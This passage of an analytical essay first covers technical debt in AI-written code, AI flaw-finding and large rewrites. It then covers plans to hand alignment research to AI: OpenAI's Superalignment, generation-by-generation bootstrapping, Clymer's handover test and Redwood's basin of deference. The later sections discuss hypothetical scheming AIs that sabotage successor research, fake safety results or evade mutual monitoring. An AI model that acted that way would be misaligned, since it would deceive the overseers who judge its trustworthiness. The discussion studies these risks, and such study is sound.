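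For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six pairs of programs that behaved identically. One version in each pair was tidy, and the other was full of long functions, dead code, repeated logic and similar faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 attempts in all, and succeeded equally often on both. On the tidy versions, it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and returned 34 percent less often to files it had already edited.

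Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the software they used to measure tidiness. The equal success rate is less convenient for their employer than the saving, so it is more persuasive. If the only cost of messy code is an extra 8 percent on the computing bill, it is worth waiting for a better model to clean it up.

But the two versions in each pair had the same architecture, and every task was a single change to a fresh copy, so the experiment tested untidiness, not poor design or the build-up of many changes. In the benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, where both could occur, the average cost of a step grew 2.2 times from the first to the last, while the share of steps that passed the core tests fell from 65 to 36 percent. These results don't establish that poor design or accumulated changes were the cause, because the later steps also involved larger programs and more requirements.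 A team also can't assume that agents will tidy up as they go. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), most of the improvement came from an agent's first cleanup pass, and later passes added code and made its parts more dependent on each other.

A decisive experiment would start with two versions of a program that do the same thing, one well designed and one that agents had built up request by request. Agents would then make the same hundred changes to both without human help, while researchers recorded the cost and the failures. If the gap stayed at around 8 percent, the objection would be largely right. If it widened with every change, the debt would be compounding for machines too. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, because a poor design that raises costs for one model might not raise them for the next.

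In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have announced a study that would answer part of this. They plan to restore established open-source projects to their state before a human fix, have agents make the fix instead, and compare how fast the debt grows from release to release. The human fixes all date from before 2021, so AI agents can't have written them. However, the plan relies on static-analysis scores, which are themselves a disputed measure. This weakness is common in the field. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that researchers usually infer how easy code will be to maintain from features of the code, without measuring the later maintenance work.

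### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team owns and the code that anyone on the team understands. It does little harm while agents can do all the maintenance. When they can't, people have to step in, and the debt determines k, the number in the cost model for how much more the work costs when the people doing it don't know their own system.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that long before AI, programmers worked with libraries they only half understood and solutions they copied from websites. But a programmer who wrote bad code at least had to think about what it was for, and someone who accepts the same code from an agent may not have.

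Older technical debt often began with a decision, such as storing years as two digits instead of four. The repairs before the year 2000 were very expensive, but people knew what needed fixing. Comprehension debt may not be visible in the code, which can be tidy, well designed and correct. The tests pass and the features ship, so nobody notices the problem. Teams keep lists of known bugs and planned rewrites, but they are unlikely to record that nobody understands how the refund code works.

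Usually nobody chose this debt either, but developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly put off understanding code that worked. One said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." Even a team that makes this choice openly doesn't know which parts of the code it will later need to understand, or how long that will take.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had written with and without AI. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants worked 20 percent faster on the code they had written by hand and found 11 percent more errors in it. Those who relied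 heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

This penalty is much smaller than the doubling in the cost model's example (k = 2). But each piece of code was a single function that the participant had produced earlier in the same session. A team returning after a year to a large program that agents wrote would presumably do worse. Tools that work more independently may also widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

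The participants also didn't know their understanding would be tested. In an earlier memory experiment that Oertel and colleagues describe, the harm from handing mental work to a tool almost disappeared when people knew they would have to remember the material. Developers who expect to maintain their code may therefore pay more attention to what an agent writes than those who expect the next model to maintain it.

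When code that nobody understands goes wrong, the obvious step is to ask an agent to repair it. Some of the developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* did this and relied on tests to check the repair. Steve Krouse compared this to paying off one credit card with another. The bug is gone, but the team now has a repair it doesn't understand in addition to the original code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* describes how this can become self-reinforcing, as developers who no longer understand a system depend on AI for decisions they can't evaluate. Krouse's comparison is slightly too harsh, though. Moving a balance to a card with a lower rate can save money, and a better model might similarly leave the team better off if it can both explain the code and patch it.

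### When an old system fails

Hidden debt is likely to be largest in old systems. In *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025), Anderson, Parker and Tan draw on interviews with developers and managers, press reports and their own economic modelling. They think AI-written code is fairly safe for the prototype of a new product, which will need major revision anyway. In an old system, it adds dependencies to a tangled set that nobody has fully documented, and inexperienced developers are less likely to notice this.

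Anderson and colleagues' example of debt coming due is the 2022 breakdown of Southwest Airlines' operations, which they trace to technical debt in the systems that assign crews to flights. The breakdown stranded more than 16,900 flights and cost the airline over $750 million. It predates AI coding, so it is evidence about neglected software in general, not about code written by agents. But it does show a weakness in the cost model, in which interest builds up smoothly. A neglected system can run for years at a modest cost and then fail within days, and a better AI model that arrives afterwards is too late to prevent the failure.

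Unfixed debt can also take up the time people need to fix it, because it "causes more fires", as one senior developer told Anderson and colleagues. Some of the article's other evidence is out of date. An engineer told them in 2025 that AI couldn't see what a company's codebase was like, but agents can now search an entire codebase. They still can't find a reason that nobody wrote down, such as why a scheduling program treats one airport differently from the rest.

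## Whether newer models clear the backlog

When a leading AI model comes out, Graham first uses it to search his company's code for security holes, slow code and clumsy design that older models missed. If that works, a company can leave problems created in spring for a model released that summer. But the same models also help people write new code, so the backlog shrinks only if they clear old problems faster than they help to create new ones.

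### The case for taking on more debt

Graham is confident partly because of the tests that AI now writes. A year earlier, they often tested nothing meaningful, and one checked that 1 equals 1. Newer models write tests that check what a program does, for instance by operating it through a web browser. An agent reorganizing messy code can run these tests after every change, so a project that accumulates tests along with messy code becomes safer to clean up.

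He also thinks most technical debt surrounds unproven ideas, such as a feature a team built before it knew whether users wanted it. If they don't want it, the team can delete the feature and its debt together. The cost model leaves this out. If a team drops half of its new features within a year, half of the cleanup it put off never needs doing. Waiting then saves work even if AI gets no better, as long as the remaining mess doesn't double in the meantime.

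SingulariTea compares shortcuts in code to business loans. A factory that borrows $500,000 at 20 percent to buy a machine pays $100,000 a year in interest, but the loan is a bargain if the machine brings in an extra $1 million a year. Shortcuts in code can also be worth taking, and more of them are when interest rates are low. In finance, most rates follow the "risk-free rate", the return on an investment that can't fail. SingulariTea's equivalent for software is how much the tools improve without any effort from the team. It argues that because AI makes a useful line of code cheaper every month, programmers should take more shortcuts than the old rules of good practice allow.

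The post opens by stating that its argument depends on coding models continuing to improve, and SingulariTea bets that they will. Unlike the factory's loan, though, a software team's debt has no fixed rate. If models stopped improving, every shortcut the team had taken in the hope of an easy repair would at once take more work to fix than expected.

### When each gain goes into more code

One Happy Fellow agrees that newer models are better at cleaning up, but worries that teams will add features until the code is as complicated as current tools can handle. A new model would clear some of the mess but also let them write faster, at 40,000 lines a day or more, so they would soon reach the new limit. When improvements in the models level out, the teams would be left with millions of lines that no person or tool can understand.

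That cycle isn't enough to cause a collapse. Suppose each new model doubles the rate at which a team makes mess and halves the cost of clearing a given amount, and the team always leaves one model's mess for the next. The team then spends the same amount on cleanup each time. If models stop improving, that amount doubles and stays there, which is unpleasant but not ruinous.

The collapse also depends on One Happy Fellow's claim, made in passing, that debt gets disproportionately expensive to fix as it builds up. If twice the mess takes four times the work, the team's bill doubles with every new model and is 64 times as large after six. The trouble then starts while models are still improving.

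Nobody has measured which of these is closer to true. The Carnegie Mellon study of Cursor suggests that the cost rises steeply, but it covered tools from early 2025, and in the later SonarSource experiment messy code raised agents' costs only slightly. A team could also avoid the problem by using part of each gain to clean up, though by Graham's own account something more urgent has usually come first.

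### Anthropic's repairs and its review queue

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts it among the long-deferred cleanup that wouldn't have happened without AI, which fits Graham's prediction. The four-year figure is one engineer's guess, but the thousandfold fall in errors is strong evidence that the repairs worked.

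Newer models also seem to create fewer new problems. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly equal by May 2026, though not all of them agree. An automated reviewer also now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. However, those bugs were already known to be important, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

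These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has unusually skilled engineers. Its code is also young because the company dates from 2021, so many of the people who wrote its oldest programs can presumably still explain them. An airline with a decades-old scheduling system shouldn't expect the same results.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company thinks even that is somewhat high. The amount of code still matters, though, because somebody has to maintain all of it, whether or not it was worth writing.

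Human review has become a bottleneck as a result. If a reviewer who used to have an hour for one batch of code now gets eight batches in the same hour, each gets seven and a half minutes. The automated reviewer makes up for only part of this. If eight times as much code contained serious bugs at the old rate and the automated reviewer caught a third of them, more than five times as many as before would still get through, though the real bug rate may well have fallen. The change in how often incidents occur at Anthropic would be a better measure of the race than lines of code, but the company doesn't report it. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

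The surge in code extends well beyond Anthropic. GitHub, where developers build most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

### Rewriting whole programs

Graham expects AI to rebuild whole products as well as tidy them. For decades, the standard advice was never to rewrite a product from scratch. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that Netscape, an early browser company, had made the worst strategic mistake a software company can make by doing so. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls his verdict and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting. Its examples include X, which has rewritten its web app, and Shopify, which is rewriting its mobile apps.

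In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes how the company used its coding agent to rewrite in Rust the software that runs that agent. The result was about 800,000 lines of code, and Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team replaced the program piece by piece, running old and new parts together, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. Even if the true cost was several times higher, it was low for that much working code.

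GitHub checked the new code with automated tests and human review. The rewrite averaged more than 6,000 lines per pull request and about 55,000 lines a week, so reviewers can hardly have weighed every line, and the tests presumably did most of the checking. Tests suit this kind of job because the old program supplies the right answers, so engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the outputs.

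For the same reason, the rewrite is weaker evidence about debt that calls for a new design. A translated program can pass every comparison with the original and still have its bad structure. Companies are also more likely to write about rewrites that worked, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often such projects fail.

Shopify's plan also shows how a rewrite can add to future work. The company is replacing the shared codebase for its mobile apps with two, one in Swift and one in Kotlin. That may make the apps better, and AI greatly reduces the work of writing the second codebase. But Shopify is also using part of the effort AI saves to produce more code that it will have to maintain, a habit One Happy Fellow warns about.

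### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Security flaws are easier to count than most other unresolved problems because the people who find and fix them publish records. AI models have become much better at finding these flaws. Their scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for this skill, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

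In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers. Anthropic (2026) keeps running totals on a public dashboard.

| What had happened by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
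| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The rows aren't strict subsets of one another, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed as of 22 May, five months earlier. By November, the number of fixes had grown more than sixfold, and the share of reported flaws with a fix had doubled from 6 to 12 percent. Although maintainers were fixing flaws faster, the number of reported flaws still waiting for a fix tripled over the same months, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

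Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, compared with another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the ledger showed only 15 more fixes.

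KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the dashboard shows 629 fixes and the ledger 217. The dashboard figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. That makes it the fairer measure of how much of the backlog has been cleared, but even by that count, seven out of eight reported flaws remain open. Some of those will be recent, since fixes take time to write. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs its own AI flaw-finding service, so neither is neutral.

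The time people have to check reports limits progress both before and after the reports go out. Anthropic said in October that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. It now lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked for them. This gets reports out faster but moves the checking to maintainers who were already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor.

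Companies fix flaws much faster when their own staff find them. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The ledger excludes these repairs because Glasswing's partners make them in their own software. Checking flaws carefully before reporting them may also help. KIberblick verified each of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 open-source projects, and counts 80 percent of them as fixed. The sample is small and KIberblick has an interest in the result, but it suggests that the rate of repair depends on how people organise the work as well as on the model's ability.

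### How an old flaw in PHP became urgent

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024, one of its developers noticed the first signs of a serious flaw while repairing something else. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it. The security team found several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking compatibility with existing software. The team needed consensus to choose one and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a structural failure.

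On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that the flaw was far more dangerous than the team had known, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Repairing it became the Foundation's top priority, but the fix still took ten weeks. When it was released on 21 October, along with a fix for a related flaw, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and the internet company Cloudflare saw exploitation attempts, according to Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

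PHP's developers weren't waiting for a better AI to fix the flaw, but anyone who does delay security fixes for that reason faces the same danger. AI audits made a theoretical worry an emergency within weeks, and attackers can use capable models to search for flaws in the same way. A new model can therefore make old, unfixed flaws more dangerous on the day it comes out, before it has fixed any of them.

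Better models also helped defenders. OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Without the AI audits, the repair might have stalled for years more, until an attacker found a way in.

But a fix helps only those who install it. Of the 5.1 million internet addresses that one analysis found running PHP, at least 758,000 showed versions too old to receive fixes. Their owners have to upgrade first and then find out whether their old websites still work. October's repair was also incomplete. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left over from the October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

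### What a later model can't work out

AI has done best on old problems where it is easy to check whether the fix worked. Anthropic's engineers could watch an error count fall, and GitHub's could compare the new program with the old one. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making a piece of AI training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

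PHP's developers had no such check. A test can show that a fix breaks other people's software, but not whether the extra safety is worth the breakage. Some of the argument over Glasswing also turns on judgments like this. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that maintainers may decline to fix because the program isn't supposed to guard against them. Reading the code more carefully can't settle whether those bugs should be fixed.

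The same difficulty can arise in the online shop with six copies of its tax formula. Suppose five of them round to the nearest cent and the sixth rounds down. Before an agent merges them, it has to know whether the sixth is a mistake or follows some country's tax rule. It can easily tell if somebody recorded the rule or wrote a test based on it. Otherwise, an agent that writes its own tests from the existing code may well record rounding down as correct. Graham's growing collection of tests has this weakness wherever AI derives the tests from unexplained code.

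A better model might get a tax question right by looking up the law, but it can't look up facts that nobody recorded, such as a discount that a shop's founder once promised a customer over the phone. A team that plans to leave its cleanup to a later model can write down such facts now, in a sentence or two each, while the people who remember them still work there.

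## The plans to hand alignment research to AI

AI companies hope that later models will help with alignment, which nobody has solved, whereas software teams leave later models work that a good programmer could do today, given the time. Jan Leike made the case for using AI this way in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He thought a complete solution might be beyond people, so he proposed a smaller target, a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike used it to mean an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

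Such a system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. It wouldn't need access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of its knowledge as long as it sometimes gave researchers useful information. Leike thought alignment had plenty of ideas but too few people to pursue them. With a system like this, a company could get more alignment research by buying more computers.

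Leike relied on the principle that judging work is often easier than producing it. A researcher who struggles to think of one good idea could ask a model for a hundred, or a million, and look for the best. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said this applies to alignment research too. He had also pointed out that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal, they can't use one written by a person either. That is true, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted in April 2025 that people who judge a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They may find it harder to get such evidence about an AI.

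Leike conceded one large drawback. Day-to-day alignment research is much like other AI research, so a system that can do it may also make AI more capable, perhaps faster than it makes AI safer. He didn't think this counted against the plan, because he expected companies to automate AI research anyway.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI had acknowledged that no known solution to alignment would keep working however capable AI became. In July 2023, it created a team called Superalignment to find one. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step.

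Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They planned to have AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for people to judge alone, and to automatically search models' behaviour and inner workings for signs of trouble. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, with enough evidence to convince other researchers.

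OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. The promise did not include computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total kept growing, the company could keep the promise with a smaller and smaller share of its machines.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company didn't keep this promise. Six people familiar with the team's work told the Fortune journalist that the team never got close to 20 percent, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had settled how to count the 20 percent, which could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and the bulk in the fourth year. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in the New Yorker, in passages quoted in *OpenAI #16*, that four people who worked on the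 team or closely with it said it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's total computing power, but OpenAI pledged a share of what it had secured by July 2023. If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, a team with 2 percent of the total would have been on schedule only if the total had grown two and a half times since that date. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem, and expected many teams to contribute, while the sources counted only what one team received. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, which is the reading most favorable to OpenAI, the company hadn't yet broken the pledge when it disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months.

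Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic, which is hard to reconcile with that defence. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It disputes the researchers' belief that it kept better hardware for work that made money.

Sutskever left OpenAI that month. Leike resigned days later, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied that safety work needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. This approach put more weight on models then in development than on theories about future ones.

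The cost model in an earlier section includes the probability, p, that a good enough AI arrives. Superalignment's history suggests a second uncertainty. An automated alignment researcher needs the same chips as the company's products, so it could arrive on time and still get too few chips to do the job.

### How each generation would align the next

The team no longer exists, but Bowkis and colleagues call the plan a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. In their sketch, each generation of agents helps people align the next, starting with Agent 0, which helps align Agent 1. Before Agent 1 goes to work, people and many copies of Agent 0 use all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. This estimate, called the overall safety assessment, has to be calibrated, which means that among systems rated 99 percent likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 should turn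 out to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work helping people align and assess Agent 2.

Each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to evaluate the agent's own alignment research. For example, they need to be able to judge Agent 1's research well enough to reach a sound verdict on Agent 2. If nobody could evaluate that research, the chain would break even if Agent 1 were honest, just as it would if Agent 1 were scheming.

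People do less of the work with each generation of AI. Early on, agents run experiments, build test environments and watch other models for bad behaviour. People choose what to study, decide what the results mean and write the safety assessment, perhaps partly by surveying research staff. Later, agents invent new lines of research and new ways to measure progress, and they write more and more of the safety assessment. People then act like a funding body that reads reports from the scientists it pays. By this description, OpenAI was still at an early stage in August 2026. It said high-level planning then made up only a minimal share of what its researchers' agents wrote.

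The chain works only if Agent 0 isn't scheming and each step up in capability is small. A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research on Agent 1 and so corrupt every later generation. If a step is too large, the researchers may find no solution and know that they have failed, or, worse, they may produce a convincing but wrong assessment and not know it.

Taking smaller steps does not guarantee safety, because it also means taking more of them. Suppose a company reaches superintelligence in ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of going well. The chance that all ten go well is about 60 percent. With twenty smaller steps at 97.5 percent each, the chance is still about 60 percent. Doubling the number of steps helps only if it cuts the risk of each step by more than half. At 99 percent each, for example, the chance that all twenty go well is 82 percent. A company also may not be able to choose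 the size of its steps. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three, and writes that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI.

This arithmetic assumes that a mistake in one generation stays in the next. The odds are much better if later agents can find and repair their predecessors' mistakes, and the more detailed versions of the plan depend on their doing so.

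### Why its proponents want AI to do the work

The main reason is time. Once AI can speed up AI development, models could improve at a pace set by machines. If making them safe still depended on people, who are slow and few by comparison, Carlsmith thinks there probably wouldn't be enough time unless companies held back a great deal. AIs doing the safety work could keep up. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who published another version of the plan in February 2025, roughly calculated that agents running ten times as fast as people could do five years' work in six months. Such agents would also avoid the nearsightedness that Ord described, because they would be studying the systems that need aligning.

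Carlsmith also argues that an aligned AI researcher of roughly human ability should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who can build the superintelligence can build the researcher. People might manage to build the researcher but need its help to build the superintelligence, so the plan seems to offer a better chance than human work alone. AI companies already assume something similar about capability, because nobody expects people to design superintelligence by hand. However, the argument leaves out the drawback that Leike conceded, which is that building the researcher could also start the rapid progress that makes time short.

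The alternatives to handing alignment research to AI may not be available. One is never to build superintelligence, or to wait until people have solved alignment by themselves. Every leading developer would have to observe a long pause, which Carlsmith worries would be hard to achieve. Another is to make human researchers more capable, for example by whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. Such researchers might have human values from the start, but the technology could well come too late. Carlsmith supports careful work on emulation and wants companies to slow down, but he thinks it unwise to rely on either.

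Even so, Carlsmith doesn't assume that the plan will work. A company might get poor alignment research even from an AI that is capable enough and isn't scheming. The field is young, so there are few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. The company might also not do the tedious work of fitting the AI to the job, or give the project too little money, staff, computing power or time. Carlsmith has no clever answer to these problems and says that people simply have to do the work. Superalignment's experience suggests that he is right to take them seriously.

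Carlsmith would first have AI do a huge amount of empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science. Researchers train a model, measure what it does and try again. Conceptual research, such as working out what would count as good evidence that a very capable AI is honest, is harder to check because people can do little more than think about it. The empirical work would include tests of different ways to check AI's work, and Carlsmith would use what people learn from it to hand over the conceptual work more safely.

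In his version, people can still check the research. The AIs could keep working while people follow what they do and intervene only when they find a problem. How much people can check depends partly on how much work the AIs produce.

### When approval becomes a formality

Clymer asks his readers to imagine agents that complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. Someone who had to approve all the results in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each task and would not understand the work. If the agents were faking safety results, nobody would know. By then the company would in effect have handed safety over to AI, or "passed the buck" in Clymer's phrase, even if nobody had decided to.

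He would prefer companies to decide deliberately, by asking whether the agents would be safer than the people they replace. People leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention after too many false alarms, so removing them could be the responsible choice if the agents were more capable and more trustworthy.

A company could test capability by watching the agents at work for several months. It could also train an AI without, for example, any of the safety research published in 2024, and see whether the AI could rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because an AI might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Clymer proposed combining several kinds of evidence. Researchers would look for signs that the agents were faking good behaviour. They would also have the agents monitor one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do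 serious harm. He considered this monitoring too brittle to rely on and wanted it only as a second layer of protection.

The company would also have to choose how much to hand over. It could give an AI the whole job of creating safe superintelligence, or only the job of building a better successor that would then take over. It could also ask an AI for advice on whether to trust that AI with either job. Clymer thought companies should ideally combine these approaches. He also wanted researchers to understand what the job would involve before they relied on an AI's advice about it, because otherwise they would not know what the AI should consider.

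Clymer's test helps choose between two options, but an AI could pass it when both are very dangerous. He says he isn't measuring the absolute level of risk. Replacing people with many copies of one model also removes some variety. A persuasive but harmful idea could spread through all the copies, while a person might have noticed it and objected. His argument therefore requires that the agents don't all go wrong in the same circumstances.

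Clymer also explains why mistakes need not build up from one generation to the next. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the centre. In the same way, agents that are basically well aligned might notice a new fault in themselves and fix it. But a hard enough push sends the ball over the edge. He didn't know whether real AI systems would behave like this.

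### The basin of good deference

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* centres on a similar picture, but with a fuller transfer of responsibility than Carlsmith's. Deference means trusting an AI's work and choices without being able to check them. In full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors. They would also make the strategic decisions and deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI. People would keep control of longer-term questions, such as how to govern the world.

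An AI is in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so without causing a catastrophe. The first AI therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it needs more than good intentions, because a well-meaning AI with poor judgement might build a powerful successor before knowing how to align it. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but doesn't know how hard it is to get an AI into it. It suggests aiming for an AI that matches the best human experts in safety research and judgement, and concedes that nobody really knows what would be enough.

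Staying in the basin takes extra effort with each generation of AI. Redwood Research calls this the deference-goodness tax and defines it as the effort needed to keep an AI trustworthy, relative to the effort needed to make it that capable. The tax could be close to zero if people had already found methods that keep working, or it could be ten times the effort spent on capability.

This tax is mostly extra time. Suppose a developer that skips safety work needs three months to reach the next level of capability. If the tax is 100 percent, a developer with the same computers needs six months to get there safely. It therefore has to start at least three months ahead of a rival that skips the safety work, unless its AI can help it gain more time, for instance by helping to reach an agreement with the rival. Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 percent, given a good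 start and a lead of around a month, but getting that good start is much of the difficulty.

Redwood Research would hand alignment research over to an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires. For messy code, the opposite choice makes sense, because a more capable model generally makes a better repair. But more capable AI systems are also more likely to be schemers, especially undetected ones. Their work is harder to oversee, and people have less chance of containing them if something goes wrong. Any capability beyond what the job requires may therefore make an AI a riskier choice for alignment work.

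Extra speed wouldn't make up for this. An AI at the level of the best human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as a person. If people need several months to make the handover safe, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast. Because of its speed, the first AI could also do a lot of research in a short time on whether to hand over to a more capable one.

However, nobody knows exactly how capable an AI must be to do alignment research. If the job requires an AI that learns from limited experience as well as the best people do, training it on far more experience than a person could ever have might make it vastly superhuman. There might then be no level at which an AI is capable enough for the job but not too dangerous. Redwood Research also worries that companies will use safety as an excuse to keep making AI more capable while they put off preparing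 to hand over the safety work.

Much of this is advice for an emergency. Redwood Research thinks that if a developer is badly rushed and can't get more time, full deference is probably the best option left. If time is short enough, it might even make sense to defer to an AI that is probably scheming. But Redwood warns that deferring in a rush carries "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be far better. A good AI adviser might well recommend slowing down too, and a company that ignored this advice would lose some of the benefit of asking.

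### What OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2026

OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after Superalignment's deadline for solving the core problems of alignment. Superalignment was meant to build an automated alignment researcher, but OpenAI now wants a general AI researcher that, it says, "can also be" an alignment researcher. That leaves open how much of its time would go to alignment.

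OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, while keeping that AI aligned. It also does not assume that it should try to get there quickly.

Pachocki wants the automated research to focus on new ideas for alignment and monitoring, and on building the safety case for each more capable system. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but doesn't prioritize this, because automating AI and alignment research is more urgent. He believes this automation is the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't conclude that researchers collectively should speed up AI.

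Pachocki also believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. On this view, the plan includes slowing down, because the automated research needs time to produce results that people can trust.

Anthropic describes several possible futures for AI development, including one in which AI systems build their own successors. Whether and how the alignment problem would be solved in that future is among the things it is least certain about. The models might be aligned enough, and good enough at choosing research questions, to find solutions that people have missed. They might also be wise enough to stop if they found none. But the rare misbehaviour of today's models might instead grow more frequent and harder to understand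 with each generation, until people lost control.

Similarly, each generation inside Redwood's basin corrects the faults of the one before, but outside it the faults can grow. Anthropic adds that people might be unable to build tools to detect which is happening. That would be a serious problem for every version of the plan, since somebody always has to decide whether the next generation is fit to take over.

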